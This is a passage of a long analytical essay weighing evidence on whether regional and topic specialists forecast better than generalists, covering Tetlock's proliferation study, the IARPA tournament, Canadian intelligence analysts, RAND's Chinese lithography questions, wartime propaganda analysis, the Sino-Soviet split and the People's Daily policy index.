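|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
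| Borders and secession, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Nearly all of the gap came from discrimination, where the specialists were much better at telling which countries would go nuclear, scoring 0.046 against 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 for the specialists and 0.003 for the others. On borders and secession, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything.

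Proliferation specialists did not exaggerate the danger, although the researchers had suspected they would, since the danger makes their work more important. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the other forecasters.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, breaks down the 25-year forecasts by country. Three countries went nuclear by testing weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Specialists had given them average probabilities of 0.75, 0.71 and 0.72, while other forecasters had given each a little over 0.5. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than the others for Iraq (0.37 against 0.49) and Saudi Arabia (0.06 against 0.14). A rough calculation from these averages and the spread of individual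 forecasts suggests that about half of the specialists' 25-year advantage came from the three countries that went nuclear, and most of the rest from giving lower probabilities to countries that did not.

Specialists did slightly worse than the others on Iran, giving it a probability of 0.52 against 0.46. Tetlock and colleagues concede that if every proliferation question had been as hard as Iran, expertise would have added almost nothing. Sceptics might say that specialists only did well on easy countries. The researchers answer that the advantage remains when they count as hard cases only the three countries that tested weapons. This answer is weak, because scoring only events that happened rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. The advantage also remains when they add Iran and other countries that monitoring agencies were watching, which is better evidence.

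The small number of events is a more serious problem. The nuclear scores cover 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, and the answer is "yes" for only ten of them. Those ten come from three countries, and five are from Pakistan. The significance test treats the 126 combinations as independent observations, so it makes the result look firmer than it is. If Pakistan had not followed India's tests with its own, the specialists' lead would have been much smaller.

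The specialists' scores also depended partly on luck. On average, they put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, while the others put it at 13 per cent, so the specialists would have scored worse if there had been a war.

The study's conditions were also poor. Participants could only answer in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a country had a 3 per cent chance had to write zero, and zeros made up 65 per cent of all answers. Participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, or about a minute per country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these faults and say the study's main value is to prompt better studies. The specialists still did well, and more time might have helped them more than the other participants.

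### From nuclear weapons to other technology policy

Going nuclear is a technology policy decision. A government chooses to pay for a difficult technology, hides or reveals the programme, and weighs how other states will respond. India is the clearest case because it had exploded a device in 1974 and nobody doubted that it could build a bomb. In 1988, participants only had to judge whether its government would change its policy and openly adopt nuclear weapons. Specialists gave this a much higher probability than the other participants did. Only four specialists forecast this one decision, but the result suggests that their advantage didn't come entirely from knowing how bombs are made.

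They specialized in a topic rather than a region, and nobody asked whether they spoke Urdu or Korean or had lived in Pakistan. The study therefore offers some support for hiring people who know a technology and how governments have treated it, but no direct support for hiring country experts.

The result on borders does not count against regional expertise either, because the border specialists had written about secession, civil war or territorial disputes and had to forecast cases from Canada to Sudan. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues ask how many people know the secessionist politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain. A Sudan specialist might have forecast Sudan's break-up better than any of the border specialists, but the study did not test this.

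The commentators offer two explanations for the different results. Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that proliferation is so technical that even well-informed outsiders miss important points and overestimate how easy it is to develop a weapon. Daniel Treisman, another political scientist, proposes that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. On this view, borders change for too many different reasons for experts to learn a pattern. Both explanations fit the data, but the commentators proposed them after seeing the results, and two topics are too few to show which is right.

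Regional knowledge may still have played a part. One participant said in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but faced strong pressure not to, and that South Asia and North Korea were different because sanctions were "no match for nationalist passions" there. The participant expected North Korea to need five to ten years, and it took nine. Tetlock and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such forecasts as a mix of insights about regions and general knowledge of nuclear engineering, game theory and human nature. They think a few questions might capture most of this reasoning: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is at risk, and whether allies can reassure it or sanctions can stop it. A nuclear engineer can help answer the first question, but the others depend on how a particular government sees the world.

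Some questions in AI policy resemble the nuclear ones. Whether a country will make its own advanced chips by 2035 depends on machines, materials and skills that few countries have. A topic specialist can rule out most candidates, while a generalist may take an official target too seriously. Technical knowledge is much less useful for predicting whether a country will pass a general AI law, because almost any legislature could pass one. The answer depends on coalitions, calendars and what the leadership wants. Those are what a regional specialist knows best, but that kind of knowledge gave Tetlock's original specialists no advantage on average. Most governments also want forecasts for the next year or two, and the proliferation specialists' lead was smallest at five years, where they did no better than someone who predicted no change.

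## Tournaments that compare specialists with generalists

Some of the nuclear forecasts that Tetlock collected ran for 25 years, but a ministry usually wants to know what a foreign government will do in the next few months. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community funded a tournament that produced many scored forecasts over periods of that length. Its comparison of gifted amateurs with professional analysts who could read secret reports hardly addressed regional expertise. The comparison was also less straightforward than the common belief that the amateurs won suggests.

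### The intelligence community's tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for US intelligence agencies, wanted better ways to collect and combine forecasts. It picked five university and industry teams to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, an account by members of one team. The intelligence community chose more than 200 questions. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, they ranged from the price of Brent crude to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA ranked the teams by their Brier scores.

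The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them, put some in teams and combined their forecasts by formula. Each year, it named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and had them work together. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The project's best formulas gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of all daily forecasts.

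According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster who was always 93 per cent sure, and right 93 per cent of the time, would nearly have matched the best superforecasters and the project's combined forecasts. One who was always 80 per cent sure, and right 80 per cent of the time, would have come about the middle of the field. Their Brier scores would be about 0.065 and 0.16, counting only the "yes" side of each question.

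In data from the project's first two years, half of the questions closed within 72 days, and the longest stayed open for 418 days. A specialist's head start from reading the local press helps most over such short periods, so these questions would have been a good test of whether specialists have an advantage. But IARPA designed the tournament to find the best way of combining forecasts, and nobody assigned China specialists to the questions on China.

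### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30 per cent

The claim first became public through a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and three colleagues later wrote up a comparison, on 139 questions, of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with All Surveys Logit, the Good Judgment Project's most accurate formula. In the market, analysts with access to classified information traded on the outcomes of events, and the price served as their joint probability. On the scale that adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", the formula scored 0.15, about 35 per cent lower than the market's 0.23.

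The most careful examination of this result is *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, who write under screen names, and Arb, a research consultancy. They originally described the winners as superforecasters, but All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. They corrected the mistake after a long argument with a reader, and the company that grew out of the project confirmed the correction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues had made the same mistake themselves in a 2017 article. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* explains that the project had no superforecaster prediction market that year, so Goldstein's team could not compare superforecasters and analysts on the same sort of platform.

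All Surveys Logit was also much more elaborate than a market price. It combined each selected person's latest forecast, giving more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The last step helps because each person usually has only part of the evidence. If many people with different evidence all say 70 per cent, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure.

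Goldstein and colleagues also tried simpler ways of combining the project's forecasts, and the results are revealing:

| Method of combining the project's forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| All Surveys Logit | About 35 per cent better |

Amateurs from the same project therefore lost to, tied with or beat the analysts depending on the formula used to combine the amateurs' forecasts. Nobody applied the winning formula to the analysts' forecasts, which might also have improved a great deal. Markets need plenty of trading to work well, and a classified market can admit only people with security clearances. The fairest comparison in the table is probably between the two markets, where neither group had a clear advantage despite the analysts' training and access to classified information.

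A weaker objection is that Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after seeing which of about 20 methods had done best, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's accuracy. But they reported that several other methods came within 2 per cent of it, so the choice can't explain much of the gap.

The scoring rule may also have helped the project slightly. It averaged each question's daily scores, then averaged across questions. Suppose a question closes after 100 days, or earlier if the event happens. If the event happens on day 10, the first day's forecast counts for a tenth of the question's score, but if it never happens, that forecast counts for only a hundredth. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by leaning towards "yes" early on. The project rewarded its survey forecasters under this rule, while traders in both markets earned rewards under a different one.

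The main problem in judging regional expertise from this market is that the analysts weren't necessarily forecasting events in their own regions. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for government, asks whether the market price reflects specialists' judgment at all, since someone who studies the Horn of Africa might have been betting on Russia's currency. Analysts chose which questions to trade on, and they might have stuck to what they knew or traded on other topics as a break from their work. The records that could show which they did are largely classified.

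The same commenter suggests that the secrecy of their information may have hurt the analysts' forecasts. In experiments, people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. If analysts do the same, Goldstein's comparison may reflect the effect of secrecy on judgment more than the value of knowing a country.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) still repeats the simple version of the claim, that the project was more accurate than professional analysts who had access to classified information. That is literally true of the best formula and the market. The comparison provides no evidence that a government should replace its Iran desk with volunteers, but a reader who doesn't know how it worked could easily draw that conclusion.

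### Markets and written reports

Most analysts write reports rather than trade in prediction markets. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 analysis reports, which covered more than 30 regions, with the forecasts of an analysts' prediction market on the same questions. They had readers turn the reports' wording into probabilities, and concluded that the market was more accurate.

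The psychologist David Mandel disputed this in *Too soon to tell* (2019). Analysts who choose to join a forecasting market may be better at forecasting than colleagues who don't, and report writers face much more pressure to justify every judgment. The five readers' average scores also ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers whose own forecasts were accurate also found the reports accurate (the correlation was 0.98). Mandel saw a more basic problem here, because the readers' numbers may have contained as much of their own opinion as of the analysts'. If so, a government can't use the study to judge whether the specialists who wrote the reports were good forecasters.

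### Political knowledge and self-rated expertise

The Good Judgment Project tested its volunteers' general political knowledge, but not their knowledge of particular countries. In 2015, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported that people who did better on these tests tended to forecast somewhat better. This is the project's best evidence that knowledge helps. But people who know a lot about world affairs may also be more intelligent or more interested in the questions, and the project found that more intelligent people forecast better. A test of general knowledge also favours breadth, so someone who has studied Brazil for 20 years could score worse than someone who reads *The Economist* every week.

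The project also asked people to rate their expertise on each question from 1 ("not at all expert") to 5 ("extremely expert"). Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, used these ratings to improve the crowd's forecasts. Their data covered 2,365 people and 166 questions between September 2011 and May 2013. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests. Of the ratings, 56 per cent were 1 or 2 and only 10 per cent were 4 or 5, so the forecasters mostly didn't think of themselves as specialists.

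Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated how over- or underconfident people were at each level of expertise and corrected for it. They tested it against a plainer model that ignored expertise and made no correction. Giving each question equal weight, the Brier scores were:

| Length of question | Ignoring expertise | Using expertise and correcting confidence |
|---|---|---|
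| 30 days or fewer | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| 31 to 59 days | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 60 days or more | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| All questions | 0.089 | 0.082 |

The gains are small, and most of them probably have little to do with expertise. The forecasters were underconfident as a group, so moving the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1 would have improved the score. The model also treats self-rated experts' forecasts as no less noisy than anyone else's, so it is a poor test of whether the experts knew more.

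People's ratings of their own expertise are a questionable measure, because a beginner who has read two articles may choose the same rating as a careful scholar who knows how much there is to learn.

### Experts and novices on eight conflicts

In a test published in 2007, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong compared experts with novices. They collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about decisions in eight real conflicts, including labour disputes, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over water. Participants read a short description of each conflict and picked the most likely outcome from a list. The experts were right 32 per cent of the time and the novices 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random guessing. The experts were confident in their answers, but those with more experience did no better than those with less.

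These figures are discouraging, but the sample is small. A rough calculation that treats every forecast as independent gives a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. The experts' true advantage could therefore be as large as 14 points, which would be well worth paying for, or the experts could be worse than the novices.

Green and Armstrong also disguised the conflicts so that participants wouldn't recognise them and look up the answer. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that an expert who knew the governments in the water dispute couldn't use what they knew about those governments' past behaviour, which is much of what regional specialists rely on. The result suggests that general expertise in conflict adds little when forecasters have only a page of description, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasters who know the parties.

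### Canadian analysts forecasting their own regions

Canada provides better evidence on regional specialists. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat advises the country's leaders, and Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former member of its staff, scored 1,514 forecasts from its reports. According to Yirka (2014), *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the forecasts came from two teams, which covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. Their probabilities were well calibrated apart from being too cautious, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

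In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could score only the 2,013 that used expressions they could convert into numbers, such as "likely." Again, the analysts showed very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident.

This underconfidence is the opposite of the overconfidence that Tetlock found among political commentators. The difference may lie in who reads the forecasts, since an analyst may have to explain a bold mistake to a superior or a minister, while a commentator rarely suffers for one. Underconfidence is also easy to correct. If events that an analyst puts at 75 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.1125. An office that kept a record of outcomes could cut it to 0.09 by telling readers that the analyst's "75 per cent" means 90 per cent. Mandel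 and Barnes found that adjusting forecasts this way removed much of the underconfidence.

The Canadian results are the best evidence in this group that people can forecast well in their own region. They do not show that regional expertise was the reason, because no generalists answered the same questions. The analysts wrote the forecasts themselves as part of their reports, and some may have been obvious. Mandel and Barnes also could not score the 44 per cent of forecasts in the larger study that didn't state a usable probability. If analysts wrote more vaguely when they were less sure, the scored forecasts would overstate their accuracy.

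The gap between senior and junior analysts comes closest to measuring the value of experience. It is consistent with time spent on a region improving forecasts, an effect Tetlock did not find. But senior analysts also have more practice writing forecasts and know better what their office considers a good one, and analysts with poor judgment may leave or miss promotion. A simple way to separate these explanations would be to have the Africa and Middle East teams forecast each other's regions.

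### Superforecasters and domain experts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored their forecasts on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-year. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

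The superforecasters had already proved unusually accurate, while the specialists only had to know their subject. Specialists chosen for their accuracy might have won, so a tie doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary, though people usually read it that way. A government that wants the best forecast should compare its best specialists with the best generalists, which none of these tournaments did.

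The result also concerns expertise in a topic, not knowledge of any country. The shared mistakes could carry over to forecasts of technology policy, because a forecaster who expects AI to improve slowly may also expect governments to respond slowly.

Comparisons on other subjects are scarce. The 2022 review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, which was unpublished and covered public health, the forecasters were about 3 per cent more accurate. In the best study the review found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. technicalities and colleagues gave only a 40 per cent chance that expertise matters more in complex fields such as machine learning.

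### RAND's test on Chinese chipmaking machines

The closest test on foreign technology comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The test concerns lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines make many kinds of chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns and are far harder to build. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines fit for mass production, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

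In October 2024, RAND put two questions to the public on its forecasting platform. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether, before 1 January 2026, China would have a machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of a recent ASML model. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) used a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Prototypes and research machines did not count for either. When forecasting closed at the end of November, the crowd put the probability of "yes" at 37 per cent on the first question and 45 per cent on the second.

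Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow who helped write the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the crowd with RAND's own analysts. She advised forecasters to learn both how the machines work and how China's chip industry is organised. She also listed ways China might catch up, including joint ventures, hiring foreign engineers, copying machines and stealing designs. Judging which of these routes China might take requires both technical and regional expertise. An engineer can judge how long it takes to copy a lens, but a China specialist may know better whether the state will keep paying for failures.

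RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compared a crowd of forecasters with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise over several rounds. ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026) reports that the two groups named similar factors and that the panel was slightly more accurate. The panel put more emphasis on how little time China had.

Later reports suggest that the answer to the first question was "no". In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and reported that China's EUV prototype had not yet made any chips. That October, *China's Mid-Tier Emergence Threatens ASML Over the Next 3-5 Years* (Sirois, 2026) reported that a state-owned firm had just begun mass production of the kind of machine ASML sells in China. If so,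 China missed the deadline by less than a year.

There is some room for argument, because the question asked for machines *capable* of high-volume work, and a firm could have built a few before producing them in quantity. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput as well as precision. A machine that printed fine patterns slowly would therefore not have counted.

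### What one resolved question can show

When the answer to a single question is "no", the forecaster who gave the lowest probability gets the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score. The crowd's 37 per cent earns 0.137. A panel that said 30 per cent would score 0.09, and a person who says 10 per cent to every question about Chinese technology would score 0.01. The panel's small lead shows only that it was more doubtful than the crowd, which could be because it knew more about lithography or just because it was more sceptical about China.

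RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) gives the crowd's probability in early November as 25 per cent, which would have scored 0.0625. By the end of the month, the crowd had raised it to 37 per cent, which more than doubled its eventual error. If the panel and the crowd score closely, whether the panel wins could therefore depend on which day's crowd forecast RAND uses.

A worked example shows how many questions a fair test would need. Suppose a panel says 25 per cent on every question in a long series, a crowd says 37 per cent, and the events really do happen 25 per cent of the time. The panel's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and its expected lead is:

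(0.37 − 0.25)² = 0.0144 per question

On any one question, however, the panel gains 0.074 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.166 if it does. The standard deviation of these gains and losses is about 0.104, so it would take about 200 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. If the true chance is 37 per cent, a panel that says 25 will still beat a crowd that correctly says 37 on a single question 63 per cent of the time.

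The EUV question will add a second result by 2030, but two results are far fewer than 200. The two questions also depend on some of the same things, such as China's access to foreign parts, so a forecaster who misjudges one of these will probably get both wrong. The comparison is also flawed because RAND changed both the people and the method, which more questions wouldn't fix. If experts in a Delphi panel do better than a crowd, the reason may be their knowledge or their discussion.

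It would be useful to add a mechanical forecast for both groups to beat. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* derives base rates from the time ASML took to develop its own machines. These imply commercial-scale Chinese machines in the mid-2030s for advanced DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, which makes the crowd's 45 per cent for EUV by 2030 look high. However, the paper's milestones aren't identical to the crowd's, and a base rate from one company is unreliable. China could move faster than ASML because it can partly copy what ASML had to invent, or slower because it can't buy the best components in the world, as ASML could.

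### The archive of RAND's forecasting platform

RAND has since closed the platform and left a public archive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative and its two predecessors, at Georgetown University and the University of Maryland, published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The 3,433 participants made 200,901 forecasts. The scored questions include some on Chinese technology, but not the ones on lithography, which RAND decided at the start not to score.

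Two questions from early 2021 show how uneven the crowd's accuracy could be. One asked about China's share of revenue from chipmaking tools. The crowd gave its highest probability, 44 per cent, to the range from 25 to 30 per cent, which was correct according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On the other question, which had answers in billions of dollars, the crowd gave 75 per cent to the two ranges between $20 billion and $40 billion and only 13 per cent to the range from $40 billion to $50 billion, where the figure fell, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

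Summing the squared errors across all five ranges gives the crowd's final forecasts a score of 0.43 on the first question and 1.05 on the second. Giving every range the same probability would have scored 0.80 on both. The crowd's average of 0.74 is slightly better, but two questions are far too few to tell whether the crowd had any skill. Both questions also concern sums of money and market shares, which depend on companies and customers as well as on policy.

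Questions closer to lithography attracted few people. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022) asked whether China's leading lithography firm would add a new machine to the products on its website. It drew 284 forecasts from 60 people over seven and a half months. Anyone who could read the firm's announcements in Chinese might have had an advantage. In such a small crowd, two or three of these people could have moved the combined forecast towards their own view, and the crowd's score would then partly reflect their accuracy.

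The platform's participants included analysts and subject experts as well as members of the public, so its crowd was not made up only of generalists. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, reports that its professional forecasters were more accurate than the crowd that year, but "professional" describes their role on the platform, not their knowledge of any country.

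Researchers can't use the archive to compare China specialists with other forecasters, because it lists people by username and shows only the crowd's combined probability for each question. With access to the 183,752 explanations that forecasters wrote for their forecasts, a researcher could identify people who cited Chinese-language sources and compare their scores with those of others on the same questions and the same days.

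## Direct tests of language skill and local knowledge

RAND's archive can't show whether forecasters who read Chinese did better than those who didn't. A few researchers have tested language skill and local knowledge more directly, by checking what people inferred from foreign texts or by comparing forecasters who live in a country with forecasters who live elsewhere. None of them studied technology policy, but their results suggest when such expertise is likely to help.

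### German broadcasts in the Second World War

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German propaganda for clues to what Nazi leaders expected and planned. Alexander George, a researcher at RAND, examined how the analysts tried to predict an opponent's actions from its propaganda in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955). He checked their inferences against German records in his book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

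The CIA's review of Alexander L. George's *Propaganda Analysis* describes how George reconstructed the reasoning behind the analysts' inferences, then compared the inferences with German war documents that had since become available. He could score only the inferences that the documents confirmed or contradicted. The book presents 20 cases, including whether Germany would launch an offensive in Russia in 1943 and where it expected the Allies to open a second front in 1942.

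The analysts inferred leaders' plans from the wording of their propaganda. They looked for slight changes in wording, or for differences between what the propagandists told different audiences. They then asked what change in propaganda strategy would explain these, and what the leaders must have known or intended to choose that strategy. Any of these steps could go wrong. For example, a phrase may disappear because an editor is tired of it, rather than because a plan has changed.

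British analysts provided the most impressive example when German propaganda began to promise retaliation. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, so they concluded that Germany had some kind of new weapon. They also thought he would not risk making the promise more than three months before he could keep it. The weapon was real, and the first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944. But weapons are often late, and the analysts could infer only when Goebbels expected this one to be ready.

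The FCC's analysts did worse than the British on this question, although they were studying the same propaganda. They also did worse on North Africa, for a simpler reason. The British analysts knew about Operation Torch, the Allied landing planned there for November 1942, and had instructions to look for signs that Germany was worried about it. Nobody told the Americans, who kept looking for signs of German concern about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Knowing German was not enough without knowing what to look for.

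George cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could be an objective tool for certain kinds of inference and that analysts could improve it. He recognised that a government might launch an attack without preparing its public, in which case its propaganda would give no sign of the attack beforehand, though analysts could still infer the operation's aims once it had begun.

Captured records are unusually good for checking such work because they show leaders' thinking as well as their actions. But George had no comparison group of people who knew the war well but couldn't read German. Any informed person might have made some of the correct inferences from the military situation alone.

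### Who saw the Sino-Soviet split

After the war, American analysts read communist newspapers in much the same way. Looking for hidden disputes in official language became a standard technique of Sovietology, the Western study of the Soviet Union. The technique's most celebrated success concerned the Soviet Union's quarrel with China. The two countries signed an alliance in 1950, and for the rest of the decade most American policymakers treated them as a single bloc.

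Ford, who worked on the CIA's estimates at the time, dates the first warning of the split to April 1952 in *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*. Two CIA units, one of them the successor to the FCC's wartime monitoring service, pointed out that Soviet and Chinese propaganda differed about Soviet aid to China's war effort in Korea and about China's status among communist countries.

In 1953, three analysts published a longer study of a dispute over doctrine between China and the Soviet Union. In 1951, on the Chinese Communist Party's thirtieth anniversary, Chinese writers had claimed that Mao Zedong had made a new contribution to Marxist-Leninist theory and that his ideas applied to revolutions throughout the colonial world. The Soviets responded with little enthusiasm. The analysts inferred that the two leaderships disagreed about something important, and predicted that any worsening of relations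 would probably show first in arguments about theory.

Outsiders would rarely notice this kind of evidence. The Chinese claims look like routine flattery, and only a reader who knows how warmly Soviet newspapers usually wrote about a friendly party's achievements would recognize a cool response as significant. In 1958, another analyst noticed the same pattern when Chinese leaders called their new rural communes a momentous event in world history and senior Soviet officials completely ignored the communes.

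In 1956, the CIA brought Soviet and Chinese specialists together in the Sino-Soviet Studies Group. Much of the evidence came from contrasts between the two countries' media, which a specialist in only one country could easily have missed. According to ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA*, the members were area experts, often with recent field experience. Walter Southard, who led the group in its early years, had served in China and never forgot the vicious remarks a future Chinese diplomat made about Russians in 1948. Donald Zagoria was an expert on Soviet official language. In HuffPost's *Two Shades of Red*, a former official recalls a long paper in which Zagoria examined the two sides' statements in meticulous detail.

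But many who dismissed the split were regional experts too. Allen Whiting, a China scholar, listed the two countries' disagreements in 1955 and concluded that they did not threaten the alliance. In 1961, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who specialised in the communist bloc, answered Zagoria by calling talk of a lasting or worsening split "naive". George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, both Russian speakers and former ambassadors to Moscow, were still doubtful about the split in May 1962. Kennan expected relations to improve in the coming months, and Bohlen was inclined to agree.

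Regional expertise therefore didn't separate the people who were right from those who were wrong, but their methods may have. The CIA group compared two sets of texts year after year, while Kennan argued that military confrontation with the West all but forced the two countries to suppress their differences. His theory was reasonable, but like the big theories of Tetlock's hedgehogs, it made contrary evidence easy to discount.

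The texts alone didn't persuade the intelligence agencies, whose joint estimates had to satisfy all of them. In 1956, the agencies expected no significant weakening of the alliance at least through 1960. In a 1960 estimate, they still judged that the forces holding the two countries together would remain stronger for the next five years than those dividing them. But by that December, they thought the two were unlikely to resolve their fundamental differences. Moscow had abruptly ordered its experts out of China in July, and the two sides had quarrelled at a series of communist conferences. Ford thinks the agencies changed their view mainly because Western intelligence services had obtained copies of many of the angry letters between the two parties.

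The early readers' forecast is hard to judge because they warned of tension rather than a break and gave no probabilities. The joint estimate of February 1962 more precisely put the chance of avoiding a split that year at no better than even. Nobody can score it fairly, though, because observers could disagree about whether the split came in 1960, 1962 or 1963, when the estrangement was publicly obvious.

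The choice of case also favors the method, because historians remember these analysts for being right. Nobody has counted the times other analysts read communist newspapers and saw signs of quarrels that came to nothing. People can also interpret the same words differently. President Kennedy took one of Nikita Khrushchev's speeches as a major challenge to the United States, according to HuffPost, while some officials thought it might have as much to do with Moscow's rivalry with Beijing.

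### The front page of the People's Daily

A statistical version of this technique makes its successes and failures easier to count. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) introduced the Policy Change Index, which tracks how the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, chooses its front-page stories. Party leaders assign subjects to the editors and approve the most important editorials, so the paper often begins promoting a policy before the government carries it out.

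The two economists collected 1,910,989 articles published between 1946 and March 2019, of which 11.8 per cent had appeared on the front page. For each quarter, they used four-fifths of the articles from the previous five years to build a model that predicted whether an article was on the front page. The model used the article's text and a few other facts, such as its length and whether it came out at a weekend. They tested the model on the remaining fifth, to measure how well it predicted the editors' earlier choices, and then on articles from the new quarter. If the editors' priorities hadn't changed, the model should have done about equally well on both.

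Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model that put nothing on the front page would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Chan and Zhong used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's front-page picks that are correct) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Index = the absolute difference between F1 on the five-year test articles and F1 on the new quarter

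Suppose 12 of 100 articles are on the front page and the model picks ten, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.73. If only four of its ten picks are correct in the new quarter, F1 falls to 0.36, and the index is also 0.36.

A fall in F1 usually means that subjects the editors used to put inside the paper have moved to the front page. For example, if the paper suddenly puts many stories about poverty on the front page, the model will miss them. The index uses the absolute difference, so a rise in F1 counts too. While reformers and conservatives are fighting over policy, front-page choices are inconsistent and hard to learn. If one side wins, the model may suddenly do better, which Chan and Zhong think happened in early 1993.

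The table shows the main hits and misses. Where the quarter in which the index jumped is named, the lead time runs from the end of that quarter because the calculation uses all of that quarter's articles.

| Policy change | Date | Warning from the index |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Months ahead |
| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | None in advance |
| Start of economic reform | December 1978 | Months ahead |
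| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform | June 1989 | None at all |
| Faster reform | November 1993 | About 7 months |
| Slower reform, more social spending | October 2005 | About 18 months |
| Stimulus after the financial crisis | November 2008 | None in advance |
| Revival of Maoist ideology under Xi Jinping | April 2013 | About 3 weeks |
| Renewed market reform under Xi Jinping | November 2013 | About 7 months |

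Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms. Their chronology contains 12 policy changes after the index begins in 1951, and a rough calculation suggests that a randomly chosen date would have about a one in four chance of falling in the 18 months before one of them. Five successful warnings out of five would therefore be very unlikely by luck. But Chan and Zhong don't set a threshold for a warning, so readers have to decide which jumps on the graph are large enough to count. The index also doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score.

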